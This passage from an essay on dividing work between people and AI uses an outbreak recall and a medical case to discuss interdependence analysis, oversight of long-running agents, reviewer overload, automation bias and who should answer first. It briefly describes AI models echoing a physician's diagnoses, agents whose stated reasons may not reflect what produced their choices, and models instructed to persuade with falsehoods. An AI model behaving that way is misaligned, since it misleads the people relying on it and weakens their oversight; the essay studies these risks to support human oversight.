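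This works because engineers can state the condition for the handover and a sensor can detect it. No sensor detects that an analyst has stopped thinking about the evidence, and an AI that can do every stage of an inquiry has no obvious point at which it must hand the work back. Taking the work back is also harder for the analyst than for a pilot who is handed an aircraft that is flying safely, because the analyst knows the first half of the inquiry only from a summary.

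Trading is still useful in the recall, because time matters. The agency might agree in advance that if a laboratory finds the patients' strain in an unopened tub at three in the morning, the AI will ask the producer to hold shipments. Someone can lift the hold a few hours later, but only the analyst can decide on the recall itself.

### Interdependence analysis

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), who were building robots to work with people, start from what the people and robots need from each other. They call their method interdependence analysis, and Adriaensen and colleagues later applied it to warehouse work.

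Johnson and colleagues separate two kinds of dependence. It is *hard* when one party lacks something the task requires, as when a robot cannot open a door. It is *soft* when a party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a progress report. The researchers suspect that soft dependencies distinguish great teams from good ones. An AI that can do every step of an inquiry has almost no hard dependence on the person, so nearly everything left to design is soft. A designer who looks only for missing abilities will therefore see no reason to involve the person.

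The procedure goes like this:

1. Break the task into steps, and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each step requires.
2. List the possible arrangements, changing who performs the step and who supports.
3. Rate each performer on each step: reliable alone, able but not always reliable, able to contribute but in need of help, or unable.
4. Rate what each supporter could add: essential help, more reliability, more efficiency, or nothing.
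5. Look for useful pairings, such as an unreliable performer and a supporter who can catch the errors.
6. For each pairing worth keeping, write down what the parties must be able to see, expect and change in each other's work.
7. Build something that meets those needs, check whether it has disturbed the other pairings, and go round again.

The sixth step contains the method's three requirements. *Observability* means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. *Predictability* means that each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. *Directability* means that each can influence what the other does, whether by an order or just a suggestion. Christoffersen and Woods had set out the same requirements under two headings, treating predictability as part of observability.

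Observability, predictability and directability apply in both directions between the person and the AI. A summary that puts hummus at the top directs the analyst, even if nobody meant it to. Johnson and colleagues also warn against maximising any of the three, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The aim is to have enough of each for the person and the AI to work together.

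The requirements follow from the ratings. For example, suppose a robot can steer around obstacles, but only a person can reliably tell whether one is passable. The robot must then stop and ask before going on, show the person a picture of the obstacle, and adjust its route based on the answer.

Their main example comes from a contest in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot through disaster tasks. For picking up a hose, Johnson's team recorded a successful sequence of movements as a script and had the robot replay it. The replay kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the automation no longer let the operator check it. The team then let the operator watch the replay step by step, but a bad step still meant abandoning the script and writing a new one. Finally, they let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. In five runs of the hose task,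 the operator and robot used 50 such scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the operator and robot recovered each time.

The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39, but this was one team in one contest, and good engineers might have won without the method. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands through one convenient tool. Clumsy joint-by-joint control accounted for the other 1 per cent, yet three of the five runs would have failed without it. Designers who remove a rarely used way of intervening may therefore remove one that people need.

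The ratings are the weak point when the table is used for an inquiry. The roboticists knew that their robot could not check its grip, but nobody can be as sure how reliably an AI model will weigh the evidence in this outbreak. A rating may also be wrong within months. Johnson and colleagues expect the table to change as the design does, but that helps only if someone keeps it up to date.

### How much involvement is enough?

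A quicker method is to give each task a single grade. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) drew on 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts to audit how far AI agents could automate or augment work across the US workforce. Its Human Agency Scale grades tasks by the level of human involvement. A common scale lets us compare an analyst's job with a librarian's, but a grade for "investigate an outbreak" gives little guidance on how to divide the work, because the analyst could be heavily involved in setting the standard of evidence or in correcting the spelling of food brands.

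The maze game from *Who Takes the Lead?* shows that the amount of involvement can be misleading. Li and colleagues built five-by-five mazes and gave each pair of person and model ten turns. Either the model's figure started two moves nearer the target, the person's did, or both started five moves away, so the researchers knew from the start of every game who was better placed. They had also tested each model alone on 50 mazes to learn whether a model that asked for help needed it. The table gives the share of first moves that each model handed to the person.

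| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model nearer | Equal | Person nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

A model that gives the person more first moves is not necessarily the better collaborator. Averaged over the three starting positions, Command R, the weakest model, gave the person 42.5 per cent of first moves, while GPT 5.6 Sol gave 27.5 per cent. But Command R's handovers did not sensibly depend on who was nearer. Even when the person had the shorter route, the pair finished only 45 per cent of games with Command R, compared with all of them with GPT 5.6 Sol.

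So involvement should depend on what the person can add at that point. That seems right, but it is harder to apply in an inquiry than in the maze. In the maze, the person's advantage is a distance, which the model could calculate from the map. Nobody can calculate how likely the analyst is to notice the tick box. The game also rewards only reaching the target quickly, so any turn given to a worse-placed person is wasted. In an inquiry, doing a step himself, even more slowly than the AI would, may help the analyst understand the next one. Li and colleagues had so few players that they rightly present their numbers as a description of these games only.

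### The recall, step by step

The table below shows an interdependence analysis of the recall. The analysis assumes that the AI can perform all six steps. For each step, it considers whose help would improve the result and whether the analyst could still lead the inquiry, from posing the question to reopening the inquiry, if he took no part in that step.

| Step | Who does it | Who supports | What the analyst must see | Who may redirect |
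|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the question and the standard for a recall | Analyst | AI finds past decisions and raises objections | The agency's rules, and his own standard in writing before any results | Analyst or his superior |
| 2. Collect and merge the reports | AI | Analyst checks a sample against the originals | How each region asked about food, and which reports are missing | Analyst; AI may propose new interviews |
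| 3. Decide who counts as a case | Analyst | AI drafts a rule and tests it | The patients just outside the rule, and what including them would change | Analyst |
| 4. Search for foods in common | AI | Analyst suggests foods the forms omit | Every food that came close, and how often healthy people eat it | Either |
| 5. Weigh the hummus against its rivals | Analyst | AI argues for the best rival and checks his arithmetic | The nine patients who did not report hummus, and any result that would change the ranking | Analyst; AI may object, and he answers in writing |
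| 6. Recommend or withhold a recall | Analyst, for the agency's decision | AI drafts the notice and tracks new cases | The harm from each possible mistake, and what would cancel the recall | The agency |

The second row changes the outcome most. The analyst leaves the merging to the AI, but he needs to see how each region asked about food. Once he does, he knows that "22 of 31" combines two different measurements. This weakens the case against the hummus, but eight of the 16 patients who answered an open question is still a high share if few healthy people eat that brand. He therefore has a reason to care about the comparison in the fourth row.

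The fifth row is the most open to dispute. If the AI weighs evidence better than the analyst does, giving him that job could make the recall less accurate, or later. An agency might reasonably have the AI weigh the evidence and the analyst look for what it missed. He would then need to see more, to work back from a finished ranking to the points that decided it. The division shown here puts his understanding of the case first, and no trial has tested whether that justifies the risk of a less accurate or later recall.

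### When the AI works for hours or days

The table assumes the analyst is at his desk while the AI works. But an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a long series of actions with little supervision, can work while he is away. He might assign it the outbreak investigation on Friday evening and find a 40-page report on Monday. By then it may have requested laboratory records, written to three regional offices and twice changed its rule for counting cases.

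Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, identify three things that a person cannot settle beforehand with such an agent. The agent's course of action takes shape only as it works. Its reports read well whether or not good evidence supports them. The agent may also change between sessions, because its developer has updated the model or because it has stored new memories. Lou and colleagues argue that people and agents may share an understanding of the situation while the people lose oversight of it. Their argument is theoretical, but the analyst's case makes the problem easy to see. On Monday he and the agent could agree about everything, because all he knows about the weekend came from its report.

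A list of steps is therefore too little for the weekend. The analyst also has to set limits that hold whatever path the agent takes. The relational framework of co-agency helps him to find them, by asking about four things. *From Fear to Framework* puts them as questions. Under initiative, who sets a process in motion? Under decision scope, which decisions has someone delegated, and how much hangs on them? Oversight concerns who can review the work, intervene or revise it, and responsibility concerns who must answer when someone contests the outcome. In *Behind the Paper*, the framework's author explains that accountability can erode while people are still present, because their roles have blurred. The framework doesn't say where any limit should lie. For the recall, the limits might look like this:

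| Step | Initiative: what the agent may start unasked | Decision scope: what it may not settle | Oversight: what it leaves for Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question and standard | Look for signs that the question is wrong | Any change to either | Proposed changes, with reasons |
| 2. Collecting | Request records and merge duplicates | Whether to contact patients | What it requested, and what never arrived |
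| 3. Counting cases | Try other rules beside the agreed one | Which rule applies | The result under each rule |
| 4. Common foods | Add foods and look up sales | Which foods to rule out | Every food it tested, including the failures |
| 5. Weighing | Draft the case for each food | The final ranking | What would have put another food first |
| 6. Acting | Alert the duty officer; request a hold on shipments after a laboratory match | A recall | The time of each alert and its grounds |

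Responsibility does not need a column, because the analyst is still responsible for the recommendation and the agency for the recall. The agency is also responsible for having let the AI agent request a hold on shipments.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes two uses of language, and the usefulness of the last column depends on this distinction. *Cybernetic* language is used to steer, and it succeeds when the world comes to match the words, as when someone says "recall the hummus" and shops clear it from their shelves. *Epistemic* language is used to inform, and it succeeds when the words match the world and a listener can check that they do. People need both, but trouble starts when a sentence has the form of an explanation and works only to obtain approval.

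Suppose the agent reports that it left out four patients because their dates did not fit. The analyst cannot tell from that sentence whether it truthfully describes a sound decision or just discourages further questions. Lumbroso's remedy is for the agent to state, for every consequential choice, what would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. Here, the agent would add that the four fell ill more than seven days after eating the hummus, and that a ten-day limit would have kept them in. The analyst could then check the dates and question the limit.

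He can also brief the agent in the same way. If he only orders it to look up sales of the hummus, it won't know when departing from the order would serve his purpose. Asking what the patients ate that their healthy neighbours did not makes that purpose clear.

Lumbroso recommends recording five things: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence and the *falsifier*, which is the finding that would overturn the choice. People and agents can fill in such a form without giving the required information. When Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers from his own projects, all ten described the consequences of a mistake instead of the evidence that would reveal it. In the recall, a falsifier like that would be "if this is wrong, the producer loses its summer sales", when the analyst needed "if the open-question regions show no excess, drop the hummus".

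An agent's stated reasons may also have little to do with what produced its choice. To test the record, Lumbroso proposes that a second reader, who sees only the record, predict what the agent would choose if one fact in the brief were different. Someone then runs the same model afresh on the brief, with and without the change, and compares the results. If the reader predicts that a ten-day limit would bring the four patients back and it does not, the record has failed a check, though the cause may be missing context or inconsistency. Lumbroso has yet to run the test, and the position paper that proposes it is based on one practitioner's experience.

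His experience does show what a person can lead without knowing every technical detail. He had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language that he did not need to read. He could verify whether the app did what he wanted. He could also read and challenge the AI systems' technical reasons, but only someone else could verify them. The recall analyst would be in the same position with a genetic comparison of bacterial strains. The analyst can still lead if he knows that he cannot test this step in the argument and asks a microbiologist who can.

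### How much can one person check?

This checking takes time, and the agent produces more to check every hour. The best evidence on what happens as that work builds up comes from software, where a developer submits each change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the main code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per active developer had about doubled, and AI had written roughly 90 per cent of the pull requests.

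The total volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and a human still approved about half without comment.

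The totals suggest that the reviewers had not stopped caring, even though the percentage of reviews with comments fell. Because volume had tripled, 21 per cent of the new total is about two-thirds more commented reviews than 39 per cent of the old one, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a more or less fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have approved the remaining pull requests without comment.

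The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But tracking reversals and fixes catches mistakes that surface quickly and misses slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. The findings also come from a single company that was keen on AI and set no limit on what its developers could spend on it.

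An inquiry gives even weaker feedback than coding does. Faulty code often breaks something, but an outbreak may fade whether or not the agency recalled the right food, so an analyst who approves a mistaken report without comment might never learn that it was wrong.

Other studies of software give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor. The rate was under 30 per cent for "fleet operators",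 presumably people who run many agents at once. People reviewed only about 50 per cent of these operators' work before such agents came into use, so part of the difference predates the agents.

AI can also do the review, as it largely did at the company in He and colleagues' study. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared developers who used AI for reviewing, or received its comments, with those who did neither, and found no link between AI review and having less trouble keeping up. Interviews suggest that overloaded developers are the ones who turn to AI review, which could hide a benefit. A second AI that checks the first agent's report may well catch errors for the analyst, but it also gives him another report to take on trust, unless it points him to something he can examine himself.

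He and his colleagues advise companies to plan reviewing capacity as carefully as output, to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The analyst can do the same before he leaves on Friday. If he will have three hours on Monday, he might check only a small sample of the merged duplicates and spend the rest of the time on the regional forms, the rule for counting cases and the nine patients who did not report hummus. If three hours isn't enough even for those, he should give the agent a smaller job or find a second analyst.

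## Deciding who answers first

An analyst who has kept the job of weighing the evidence can still lose it if the AI's ranking is on his screen when he starts. Dividing the work settles who judges the hummus against the alternatives, but not whether he forms a view before reading the AI's. People who read a finished answer first often never form their own view.

### When an answer is there from the start

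Shaw and Nave (2026) measured this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

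Each puzzle had a chat window beside it with an AI assistant (GPT-4o), which participants could consult or ignore. They did not know that the assistant's instructions made it give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short rationale.

In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not. The last two figures include the puzzles, nearly half, on which people never opened the chat. When they did open it and the answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time, compared with 73.2 per cent over all three experiments. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

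The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the assistant's effect. More than half of the answers were wrong even without the assistant, so some people had probably already thought of the tempting answer and took the chat as confirmation. The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of that effect. Shaw and Nave also recorded participants' answers but not their reasoning, so they counted anyone who worked through the rationale and was fooled by it as having surrendered.

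Participants with the assistant were also more confident than those without it (77 per cent versus 65 per cent), even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers.

A 30-second limit in the second experiment made people less accurate but left the gap between right and wrong advice about as large. The third experiment changed behaviour more. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they looked up, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong answers. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment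 doesn't show which of them helped.

Sometimes the best response is not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the AI model almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline any question. In the first experiment, they declined 36 per cent of questions when they had no AI and 6 per cent when they could consult one. In a replication, they declined 44 and 3 per cent.

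In another experiment, the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent with AI available, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people ten cents for a right answer, took ten cents for a wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. People with AI declined to answer 8 per cent of the questions, up from 2, while people without it declined 41 per cent. The incentives led participants to consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but restored little of their willingness to admit they didn't know.

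These participants could look at the AI's answer before forming their own. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made people answer first. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. Each then had short conversations about five of the questions with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

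When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded them in the fifth 95 per cent of the time, and one that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them 61 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 per cent, because students had no way of knowing about the second model's errors. Jones and colleagues estimate that students would have switched about 40 per cent of such uncertain answers by chance.

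They then made the test harder by choosing, for the fifth conversation, the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. Without feedback, the model still talked 38 per cent of students out of the right answer when it had always been right before, and 48 per cent when it had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, it persuaded 67 per cent when it had always been right and 21 per cent when it had always been wrong. Overall, conversations persuaded 42 per cent of students, compared with 17 per cent for a bare message stating the wrong answer.

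Having one's own answer gives some protection, but an argument can weaken that protection. The researchers instructed the model in these experiments to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things, so it is a poor stand-in for an ordinary assistant, though a better one for an assistant that is sincerely wrong and good at giving reasons.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

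Physicians given AI recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since the other three cases had no planted errors, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than none.

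### What planted errors can and cannot show

Wrong answers were far more common in these experiments than they would be with a good model on ordinary questions. They made up half of the advice given to Shaw and Nave's participants and nearly all of the advice given to Marcoccia's. Marcoccia and colleagues found that stronger models often answered even the film questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest ones. Studying how people handle errors requires many errors, so these experiments can show how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often they would get one or whether they are better off with the AI overall.

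Shaw and Nave's own numbers suggest that they usually would be. In the first experiment, access to the assistant added 25.2 percentage points when it was right and cost 14.3 when it was wrong. If it is right on a share *p* of questions, access changes a person's accuracy by

25.2*p* − 14.3(1 − *p*) points,

which is positive whenever *p* is above about 0.36. An assistant that was right nine times in ten would add about 21 points. This assumes that people behave the same way however often the assistant errs. They may well check less when errors are rare, which would make each error more costly, but with a good assistant there would still be a large gain on average.

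Studies with fewer or no planted errors are consistent with this. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested an AI that reads tissue images. In 5,264 AI-assisted readings, pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one 477 times and lost accuracy 32 times. Only 12 of those 32 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. An image classifier's answer contains much less detail than a chat model's, so there is less in it to persuade anyone.

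*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians copied the chatbot's assessments in real consultations. If they had, their notes should have differed from those of colleagues who worked without it, but a classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about influence on a single hard case, which an average could hide. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) names both a benefit and a harm in its title.

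Planted errors also resemble ordinary use in a way that should worry experts, since users of a reliable model should expect a run of good answers followed by a bad one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

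Someone leading an inquiry, then, needs to know more than the average gain when deciding whether to read the AI's answer first. The doctor with the sodium case may make better decisions over a year by doing so, but she still has to notice if the diuretic is the wrong explanation for this patient. The planted-error studies are the best evidence of how likely she is to notice.

### The possible orders

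The doctor used the most common order, in which the AI answers and the person reacts. This order is quick and helps people who would otherwise have missed something, but it also makes them more deferential. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin diagnosis. The physicians generally held up well against wrong advice. But *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. It gives no figure for the size of this effect.

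People may keep trusting a first answer after later evidence contradicts it. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians continued to trust an AI's classifications even when the results they saw showed that the classifications were wrong. In the second experiment, they did not notice that the treatment they were following had no effect on anyone.

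When the person answers first, the doctor writes down the causes she thinks likely before asking the model. She then has something to compare its answer with, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. This takes time, and she may cling to what she wrote. If she pastes her view into the chat along with the case, it may also influence the model's answer.

She can avoid that by working in parallel with the model, so that each answers without seeing the other's view and she compares the answers afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent judgements instead of giving people advice, using a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In two sets of skin cancer cases, this took an average of 1.33 and 1.35 people per case, so about one case in three needed the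 second person.

That takes little effort for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but in an inquiry, agreement on the answer isn't enough. The doctor and the model might both give the diuretic as the cause because neither took the drip into account. She would do better to compare their reasons too, and to check most carefully any fact that only one of them used.

A system can also hold the answer back until the person asks for it, but this does little if people always ask. Marcoccia and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment twice, once with advice on request and once with advice that appeared automatically. Without money at stake, people declined 2 per cent of the questions in the first version and 1 per cent in the second. With money at stake, they declined 8 and 7 per cent. People who had to ask for advice did so on about five of the six questions. Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat only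 about half the time, perhaps because people feel more able to solve a puzzle than to recall a forgotten film costume. Making people ask therefore protects them mainly on questions they already think they can answer.

### Cognitive forcing

Designers can also use *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought the idea into AI research and tested it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient with a better one. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. One design showed the advice only on request, another made people choose first and then let them revise, and a third made them wait for it. The comparison groups either saw the advice immediately, with an explanation, or had no AI.

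The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. People using them followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice immediately with an explanation. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, even though Shaw and Nave found that these people were already less likely to surrender.

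This dislike matters because a forcing step works only for people who can't easily avoid it or who have chosen it for themselves. A hospital can require its doctors to write a diagnosis before the AI's answer appears, but a doctor who finds this tiresome can type "unclear" and carry on. Someone using an AI model at home can switch to one that answers straight away.

A gentler approach is to show people where to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light, which the researchers derived from three other language models.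 These physicians scored significantly higher than the rest.

The light interrupts people less than a forced first answer, because it prompts extra thought only on some cases. But it depends on the other models to detect the error. If all the models make the same error, the light will be green when the physician most needs a warning. And a physician who reads more carefully only when the light is red is no longer deciding what to check.

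The language-model experiments by Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues did not test withholding an answer for a fixed time. The case for doing so still relies on research that used pictures of meals. The choose-first design has been tested in a more relevant setting, with doctors and a language model.

### The trial with 70 clinicians

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two main orders directly. They recruited 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in training, and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

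The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered the case, read the AI's analysis and then answered. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google or medical databases. They then pasted the case and these answers into the chat, read the AI's analysis and kept or revised them. In both groups, the AI could also compare its analysis with the physician's, listing agreements and disagreements and critiquing each diagnosis.

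| Who answered | Average score | Compared with conventional resources |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% | – |
| Physicians, AI second | 82% | +6.8 points (95% interval 4.0 to 9.6) |
| Physicians, AI first | 85% | +9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The first row shows the AI-second physicians' own answers before they saw the AI, not the answers of a separate group, so some of their later gain may have come from taking a second look at the case. The abstract reports 90 per cent for the AI alone, which is close to the median. The difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it was not statistically significant.

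After adjustment for cases and participants, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group, with an interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap, so it gives no good evidence that the orders differ in overall score, and no evidence that they are equal. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 per cent higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. It was also about a minute faster per case, though that difference became significant only after the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

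The AI alone outscored the physicians by 12 points, and on a test like that, the more closely people follow the AI, the better they will do. This may explain the modest advantage of letting the AI go first. A physician who copied its answers without reading the cases would have scored about 87 per cent, above the average of either group. The trial gives an idea of how much accuracy physicians lose by thinking first when the AI is very good. It wasn't designed to measure the benefit of thinking first, which would appear on cases where the AI is wrong, and in whether the physician can explain the decision afterwards.

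It does contain hints in both directions. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12. So physicians who had already committed to an answer sometimes replaced it with a worse one. A third of the AI-second group asked the AI nothing beyond the required input, compared with 11 per cent of the AI-first group. All the physicians in that third still changed something in their answers.

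The most useful finding for designers is that the AI's answers matched the physician's far more often when it had seen them first, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view. Everett and colleagues checked this by taking 29 cases from each group and counting how often all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list. This happened in 3 per cent of cases when the AI had not seen the physician's answers and in 48 per cent when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24 to 52 per cent.

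The check was small, covered only two of the six cases and was not part of the original plan. The AI may have included the physician's ideas to be thorough. Still, a second opinion that starts from the first is much less useful for testing it, and a physician who sees her own three diagnoses on the AI's list will naturally feel surer of them. Telling the AI to ignore her view was not enough to stop it from repeating her diagnoses, as one might expect, since models tend to echo their users. The reliable remedy is to keep her answers out of the chat until the AI has finished.

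Everett and colleagues call their trial exploratory. It used written cases, which leave out the work of gathering the facts, and it ran in the winter of 2024–25. Current models are much stronger, so people probably lose more by ignoring them and have fewer errors to catch. The errors that remain may be harder to spot.

### A rule for choosing the order

A reasonable default is for the person to answer first if a mistake would be serious, there are a few minutes to spare, and the person knows enough to have a view worth recording. The AI should answer without seeing that view. In other cases a different order may be better, and the evidence is stronger for some of these choices than for others.

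| Situation | Order | What the evidence supports | What is still a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no time, or a mistake is cheap and easy to undo | AI first | Physicians did better with AI first than with conventional resources (Everett and colleagues) | Which mistakes count as cheap |
| A mistake is serious, there is time, and the person knows the field | Person and AI separately, then a comparison | Seeing the AI's answer first increases deference (Columbia DBMI); the AI's list moves towards a view it has read (Everett and colleagues) | That this order catches enough extra errors to repay the time |
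| A mistake is serious, and the person doesn't know the field | Person sets the question and standard, AI answers, someone who knows the field checks | People give way most easily when they are unsure (Jones and colleagues) | That setting the standard first helps a novice |
| Similar decisions recur, and results come back quickly | Either order, with every result shown to the person | Feedback helps people tell good advice from bad (Jones and colleagues), as it did together with payment for Shaw and Nave | Whether the improvement lasts |

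The third row is the hardest to get right. A novice asked to guess first may abandon the guess after reading the AI's first fluent paragraph. They can still write down what they want to know and what would change their mind, which gives them something to check the answer against, even though they can't judge all of it.

Stakes and time can also favor different choices about who answers first. If the patient starts having seizures, the doctor should take the fastest good answer she can get and examine the reasoning once the patient is stable. In the actual case she had hours, so she could have spent two minutes writing down the diuretic and the drip as possible causes, with the test result that would count against each, while the model worked on the same chart in a separate window.

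The analyst has a different problem, because his agent finished on Saturday and its ranking is at the top of the 40-page report. He can ask it to put the ranking in a separate file. On Monday morning he would then look at the regional forms and case counts and write down which food he suspects, and how strongly, before reading the agent's conclusion.

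## Choosing what the AI shows: an answer, reasons, evidence or questions

Whether the person or the AI answers first, the person eventually reads the AI's output, and designers can choose what it contains. From the same chart, a model could give the doctor an answer, an answer with reasons, the evidence on several possible causes, or questions about her patient. Each leaves her with a different task. The screens below all respond to her original question about what was causing the low sodium.

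### A bare answer

> Most likely cause: the diuretic. Stop it today.

She can read this in two seconds, and nobody could mistake it for an examination of the case. She needs nothing more if she can check the answer easily, but if she can't, the lack of support should make her cautious.

In practice it may do little. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions that few people can answer, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

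When the AI gave only a bare answer, participants accepted 78.2 per cent of the wrong answers and only 67.2 per cent of the right ones. They probably accepted more of the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong. Participants had almost nothing to help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but about two-thirds of them wanted to ask a follow-up question.

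### An answer with reasons

> The diuretic is the most likely cause of the low sodium, and I recommend stopping it today. Diuretics of this type often lower sodium in the first weeks, and the patient started this one last month. Heart failure and an underactive thyroid are less likely, because the patient has no swelling and a recent thyroid test was normal.

Reasons are supposed to let the doctor check the answer. She can look up the thyroid test and examine the patient's ankles, and if either reason is false, she has caught a mistake. But this screen doesn't mention the drip, and she can't discover that by checking the statements on it, even if they are all true.

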